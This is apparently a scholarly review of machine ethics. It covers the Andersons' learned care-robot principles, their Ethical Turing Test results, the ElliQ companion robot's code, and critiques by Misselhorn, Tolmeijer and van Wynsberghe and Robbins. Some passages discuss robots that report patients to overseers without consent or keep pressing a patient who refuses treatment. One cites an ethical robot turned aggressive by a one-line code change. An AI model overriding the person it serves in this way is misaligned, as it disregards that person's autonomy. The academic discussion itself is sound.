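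In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) found the same weakness across the field. They reviewed the main systems that reason explicitly about ethics, including GenEth running on a Nao simulator. The case studies either gathered evidence in very simple ways or had an outside source supply it in the right form, and the researchers concentrated on the reasoning that followed. Dennis and Fisher also doubt that one method can supply all the scores. Readiness depends mostly on battery charge, while the patient's good is far more abstract, and a simulation that predicts collisions is of little use for predicting a loss of autonomy. They propose a separate evidence-gathering component for each ethical feature, with a central program to weigh the results. CPB could serve as that central program, but the components would still have to be built.

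### A companion robot in 2026

ElliQ, a commercial robot for older people who live alone, gets its norms very differently. It resembles a desk lamp with a touch screen beside it, runs on large language models and can track medications. Washington State began covering it under Medicaid, the public health insurance program, in 2026. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the documents that guide ElliQ's behavior. Two of the paper's authors work for the manufacturer, Intuition Robotics, one as its chief executive.

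The company's founder drafted the first principles in 2016, before the product existed, and the team revised them as problems came up during development. The code of ethics has six principles, on matters such as honesty about being a machine, the user's wellbeing and the priority of human relationships. An internal document on the robot's persona and character also lists things that ElliQ must never say or do, even if the user asks. Many of the robot's day-to-day goals come from the user. If a caregiver suggests a goal, ElliQ must get the user's agreement before promoting it. Health professionals whom the user has connected can set some goals themselves, such as medication instructions.

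The two approaches differ most clearly over reporting. The Andersons' robot contacts an overseer when a refusal becomes serious enough, whether or not the patient agrees. Under Intuition Robotics' code, ElliQ shares data only with the user's explicit and specific permission. The code requires the robot to act in the user's best interest and to follow the user's wishes "when possible", but it has no rule comparable to the ten clauses for cases where the two conflict. Berlinger and colleagues studied what the company wrote, not how ElliQ behaves when someone refuses a medication.

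## Do ethicists agree enough, and is the method top-down or bottom-up?

CPB learns from ethicists' verdicts, so it needs ethicists who agree. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that some people consider all value judgments relative to a society or an individual. They reply that in many particular cases ethicists agree on which features matter and what to do. This does not require agreement on theory, since a utilitarian and a Kantian can agree that a car should brake for a pedestrian even if they disagree about why.

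The Andersons expect more agreement about how machines should behave than about how people should. They explain why in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a joint reply to critics that gives the separate views of eight authors. When people discuss how to treat each other, they have their own positions in life to protect, and the Andersons think this matters less when the question is how a machine should treat them. They compare the situation to Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they will be in society. The comparison is imperfect because people usually know whether they are the patient, the nurse or the daughter who pays for the robot, and these three may want different things from it.

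The Andersons say machines should not make decisions in areas where ethicists disagree. This restriction protects CPB from many counterexamples, but Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of 48 systems, that declining to act is also a moral choice. For instance, keeping autonomous cars off the road means accepting accidents that they could have prevented.

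Susan Anderson came to a similar view about cars. In the 2021 interview by Anderson and colleagues, she said that until recently she and Michael had opposed autonomous machines wherever life-and-death decisions arise, partly because even ethicists disagree about such decisions. She now made an exception for driverless cars because she expected them to kill fewer people than distracted, tired or impaired human drivers. To win public acceptance, she would ask people what the cars should do in various potentially fatal situations and adopt the majority view, probably separately for each society. In these cases, a public vote would replace the consensus of ethicists that CPB relies on. She considers this consistent with her view that only humans should make life-and-death decisions, since humans would have set the rules. By that standard, however, every decision a CPB robot makes is also a human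 decision.

Keeping a robot away from disputed cases is also hard. Designers can exclude a whole field of work, but ethicists may disagree about one case in a field and agree about the next. A CPB robot that meets a disputed case will still rank its actions and perform one. As a possible refinement, Anderson and Anderson mention attaching a probability to each clause, based on how large a majority of ethicists supported its cases. A robot could then call a person when its choice depends on a narrow majority.

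### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson tested their principles with what they call an Ethical Turing Test. Ethicists and the system consider the same dilemmas, and the system passes if a "significant number" of its answers match the ethicists'. In Alan Turing's original test, by contrast, a judge exchanges messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. The Andersons' test had 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: medication reminders, treatment refusals, search and rescue, and assisted driving.

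Five ethicists took the 28-question test, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched the system's. One ethicist agreed with the system on every question, two on 25, one on 24 and one on 21. For each question, most of the ethicists gave the same answer as the system.

The ethicist with the perfect score was the project's own. Without that person, agreement falls only slightly, to 95 of 112 answers (85%), but the majorities change more. The other four ethicists gave 17 dissenting answers on 11 questions, with no more than two on any one question, so six questions must have had two dissenters and five must have had one (6 × 2 + 5 = 17). The outside ethicists were evenly divided on those six, and the project's ethicist broke the tie in the system's favor. Most of them agreed with the system on the other 22. Anderson and Anderson do not mention this split, but it follows from their totals.

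Seventeen of the 28 questions were training cases. The principles fit those cases by design, so the answers show whether other ethicists share the verdicts behind the principles, but not whether the principles work in new situations. The text gives no separate score for the other eleven questions. Based on the totals, the outside ethicists' agreement on those eleven could be anywhere from 61%, if they included all the disagreement, to 100%. One of the eleven was about a driver slightly over the speed limit, which the six driving cases don't settle.

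Treatment refusals caused the most disagreement. The Andersons are not very worried by this, because they think people are less likely to use a machine for such a sensitive decision. Yet EthEl's rule for reporting a patient came from this domain, and whether to keep pressing someone who has refused medication is still a sensitive question when a robot does the pressing.

Anderson and Anderson believe they could raise the score by rewording the questions to bring out the relevant features. That might work, but it would also lead the ethicists to see each case in a particular way. An ethicist who disagreed because she saw a different feature would have less chance to say so.

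Tolmeijer and colleagues argue more generally that such tests lack an undisputed standard of correctness. Researchers can check an image classifier against the facts, because an image either shows a giraffe or it doesn't, but whether there are objective moral facts is controversial. Ethicists are sometimes deeply divided on fundamental questions, and some researchers doubt that ethicists have special expertise. Public opinion is also an unreliable standard, since much of the world once accepted slavery, and the law doesn't cover most everyday conduct, including most lying. Tolmeijer and colleagues still think the practical problem is limited, because experts and the public largely agree about ordinary situations. That agreement supports the Andersons' choice of narrow, everyday domains better than a test with five ethicists can.

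### Whose values should a care robot follow?

The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn considers the Andersons' system the most detailed and promising attempt at a care robot with moral capacities. But in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot. Design and Implementation* (2019), she objects that it relies on ethical experts, recognizes too few values and cannot adapt to the individual patient.

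Misselhorn doubts that ethics has experts in the way other disciplines do, because reasonable people hold incompatible moral views and a liberal democracy lets them choose their own idea of a good life. She thinks moral decisions must be justified in terms of the interests of those affected, in this case the patient, the relatives and the caregivers. She adds that Ross started from the intuitions of "thoughtful and well-educated people", not of professional ethicists. Patients can misjudge what they are owed, as when an old man feels useless and thinks he deserves no treatment. She would discuss such views with patients in interviews and focus groups instead of letting experts decide for them.

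The Andersons do not address Misselhorn in their 2019 replies, but Michael Anderson defended ethicists' expertise in the 2021 interview. He said that people overlook it because they make "ethical" decisions every day, and that they decide intuitively, in a way that is biased, inconsistent and takes no account of many relevant factors. This is a good reason to have ethicists look for contradictions between cases, but a weaker reason to let them decide how much privacy an old woman should give up for her safety, because they don't learn from their training what she cares about.

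Misselhorn's complaint that there are too few values is about papers from 2008 and 2011, which used only autonomy, beneficence and nonmaleficence. She would separate physical health from mental well-being and add dignity, self-respect, bodily integrity and the privacy of patient data. The method allows a longer list, since the later eldercare robot has seven duties and GenEth can add more when a case requires them. But none of the seven is about privacy or dignity, even though the Andersons had objected to an apparent breach of privacy in the demonstration video.

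The lack of adaptation is harder to fix. Misselhorn gives the example of a patient who has not moved for some time. One who fears that something could happen to her may be glad if the robot checks on her, while another who values her independence may find it annoying. The Andersons' robot would treat both alike. Misselhorn argues that the Andersons cannot change this because they have handed moral judgment over to experts. Her claim goes too far, since the principle only compares scores, and an interruption could score as a more serious violation of autonomy for one patient than for another.

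But the Andersons have not taken that step. In the joint reply by Poulsen and colleagues, the Andersons discuss a patient who asks her robot for a fourth glass of wine. They think the learned principle should resolve the conflict between respecting her autonomy and preventing harm. For further guidance they turn to the patient's doctor, who may have told the robot to contact the doctor if the patient starts drinking heavily. They do not suggest asking the patient in advance how she would weigh such risks.

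Misselhorn's alternative begins with interviews in which old people say which values matter to them in care. She organizes the answers with Martha Nussbaum's capability approach, an ethical theory about what people need and are entitled to for their well-being, such as bodily health and the chance to form their own idea of the good. Researchers then write scenarios in which these values conflict in daily care. Each new user first chooses between options in the scenarios, and the software builds a profile of how the user ranks the values. It keeps adjusting the profile as the user rates the robot's decisions. The robot also checks its own functioning and switches itself off if there is a serious safety problem.

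This was only a plan, and Misselhorn restricts it to people who live at home and can still make fundamental decisions about their lives. She excludes care homes, as well as self-driving cars, which affect many people besides their owners. The plan therefore offers little to people with dementia. Even a competent user might rank autonomy first and then refuse treatment for a bad reason, like the MedEthEx patient who had convinced himself that he didn't have cancer. Unlike the Andersons' original rule, a ranking of values doesn't take account of such reasons.

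The computer scientist Adam Poulsen, who contributed to the joint reply, would combine adaptation with fixed limits. His example is an autonomous wheelchair that lets an impatient user steer but takes back control if she is about to hit something. He reports that a study with 102 participants found a care robot that adapted to each user's values to be acceptable and usable.

### Should robots make ethical decisions at all?

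Misselhorn wants a better moral robot, but van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, question whether anyone should build one. They use "artificial moral agent" to mean a robot that reasons about moral questions without a person's direct input. They examine machine ethicists' reasons for building such robots and find none of them good enough. The Andersons answered in the joint reply.

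| Reason for building moral machines | Objection by van Wynsberghe and Robbins | The Andersons' reply |
|---|---|---|
| They are inevitable | A machine can work in a morally charged setting without a moral role. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, leaves the decision to the operator. | Developers are already making autonomous machines whose actions matter ethically. Humans should stay involved where the ethics is disputed. |
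| They prevent harm | Safety features and limits on use are enough. | Ethics requires the best action, not just a harmless one. A robot may have to push a child down to stop him from running in front of a car. |
| Complex robots are unpredictable | Restrict the setting. Nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, but this is harmless. | A learned principle governs everything the robot does, ideally even in unforeseen situations. |
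| They increase public trust | It is inconsistent to expect a machine to be both unpredictable and trustworthy, and people cannot see inside a black box. | People can inspect the principle and the cases behind it, and the learning process removes contradictions. |
| They can refuse immoral requests | The right answer is often unclear, as with the fourth glass of wine. | The principle exists to settle such conflicts between duties. |
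| They could reason better than humans | This assumes a known standard of moral truth, and relying on machines could erode people's own moral skills. | Evolution made people favor themselves and their group. Machines need not share this bias and could be role models. |
| Building them improves our understanding of morality | Human morality depends on emotion, circumstances and evolution, so ethical theory alone cannot explain it. | The work reveals unstated principles and inconsistencies in ethicists' judgments. |

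The Andersons are most convincing on harm. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would call these machines "safe robots", but a safe robot can still treat people badly. Fabio Fossa, another contributor to the joint reply, imagines a very weak patient of sound mind who has decided to stop eating. If her robot keeps feeding her without injuring her, the problem is moral rather than one of safety.

In their reply on complexity, the Andersons claim more than CPB can deliver. A principle will produce some ranking in an unforeseen situation, but the ranking may be wrong. For instance, the eldercare robot's clauses could make it try to rouse an immobile patient when it should call for help. The Andersons themselves rely on the remedy that van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommend, by developing a separate principle for each limited domain.

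The Andersons can point to a readable principle as a reason to trust the robot, although people would also need to inspect the decision tree that supplies the scores. The roboticist Alan Winfield, also a contributor, doubts that people would trust a robot because it is ethical. He suspects that an old person would come to trust a robot because it consistently behaves as she expects, and he notes that nobody has run the field trials that could settle the question.

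The objection about moral truth remains unanswered. Human bias may explain why people often judge badly, but not how anyone would recognize a machine that judges better. In practice, the Andersons' standard is the consensus of ethicists, who have the same evolutionary history as everyone else. The Andersons' only response to the worry that people will lose moral skills is to hope that people will learn from well-behaved robots.

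The Andersons also do not respond to van Wynsberghe and Robbins's main demand, a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. Winfield called a moratorium premature in 2019, because explicitly ethical robots existed only as laboratory prototypes. But he raised a danger that the Andersons do not discuss in the exchange. He and Dieter Vanderelst had turned an ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one by changing less than one line of code. A CPB robot could be just as vulnerable, since reversing its ranking of actions would put the worst ones first.

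### Top-down, bottom-up or both?

In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen distinguish three ways to design an ethical machine. In a top-down design, programmers start with general moral principles, such as Kant's categorical imperative or Asimov's laws, and the machine works out what they require in each situation. In a bottom-up design, the machine learns how to behave from examples or experience, without stated principles. A hybrid design combines the two.

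CPB is better described as a hybrid than as top-down, because it is bottom-up while it learns its principle and top-down when the robot applies it. Misselhorn classifies the Andersons' approach as top-down because it starts from the principles of biomedical ethics. The duties in MedEthEx and EthEl do come from those principles, but duties can conflict, and the rule for deciding between them came from cases. In GenEth, even the duties come from cases.

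Tolmeijer and colleagues classify MedEthEx and GenEth as hybrid but EthEl as top-down. The difference makes sense if each label describes a single system, since EthEl reused MedEthEx's rule and did no learning of its own. Tolmeijer and colleagues classify slightly less than a quarter of the systems in their survey as hybrid.

Misselhorn's proposed robot is also a hybrid, but it never stops learning from its user. A CPB robot learns its principle from ethicists before it starts work. Its makers can test the finished principle and know that it won't change, but the patient has no say in it. Patients can influence what Misselhorn's robot learns, but its makers cannot know in advance what that will be.

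The duties can also make CPB look more top-down than it is. Susan Anderson rejects any hierarchy of duties, and the learned rule relies on thresholds, which a ranking of duties cannot express. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, nevertheless describe the duties as a hierarchy that the Andersons reorder from case to case. They argue that the same reordering would resolve conflicts between Asimov's laws, and that the duties are therefore no fundamental advance.

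Two other systems make the role of the learned principle clearer. Marcello Guarini trained a neural network on cases of killing and letting die with different motives and consequences, then had it classify new cases as acceptable or unacceptable. He wanted to know whether a machine could judge cases without rules, as moral particularists believe people should. Given a new case, Bruce McLaren's program SIROCCO finds past decisions of the National Society of Professional Engineers and sections of the society's code of ethics that seem relevant. Guarini's network gives a verdict without stating a reason, while SIROCCO offers material for reasoning but no verdict. CPB gives both a verdict and the clause of the principle that supports it. Anderson and Anderson group the other two systems under casuistry, the practice of settling new cases by comparison with old ones, but Tolmeijer and colleagues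 classify Guarini's network as hybrid and SIROCCO as top-down.

CPB drops details of individual cases to derive a general principle. SIROCCO can return a whole earlier case for an engineer to read, but GenEth reduces each case to a few numbers. The Andersons chose this because they want the "distilled core" of ethical decisions. Particularists would object that the same feature can count in favor of one action and against another. For example, pleasure is usually a reason to do something, but a bully's pleasure in hurting someone is not. GenEth assigns each feature a single duty, so an ethicist would have to enter innocent and cruel pleasure as separate features.

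Such distinctions could multiply, and Misselhorn mentions a related difficulty for top-down designs, the frame problem. Almost any new information might matter, and no fixed set of rules can specify in advance which will. She accepts that principles can still cover part of morality. In the 2021 interview, Susan Anderson replied that a robot in a limited domain needs only a limited number of features. It also never has to decide whether a situation raises an ethical question, because it uses the principle to choose every action. But the robot still has to detect the facts that should change the scores. It may register both a fallen patient and a sleeping one only as "persistent immobility".
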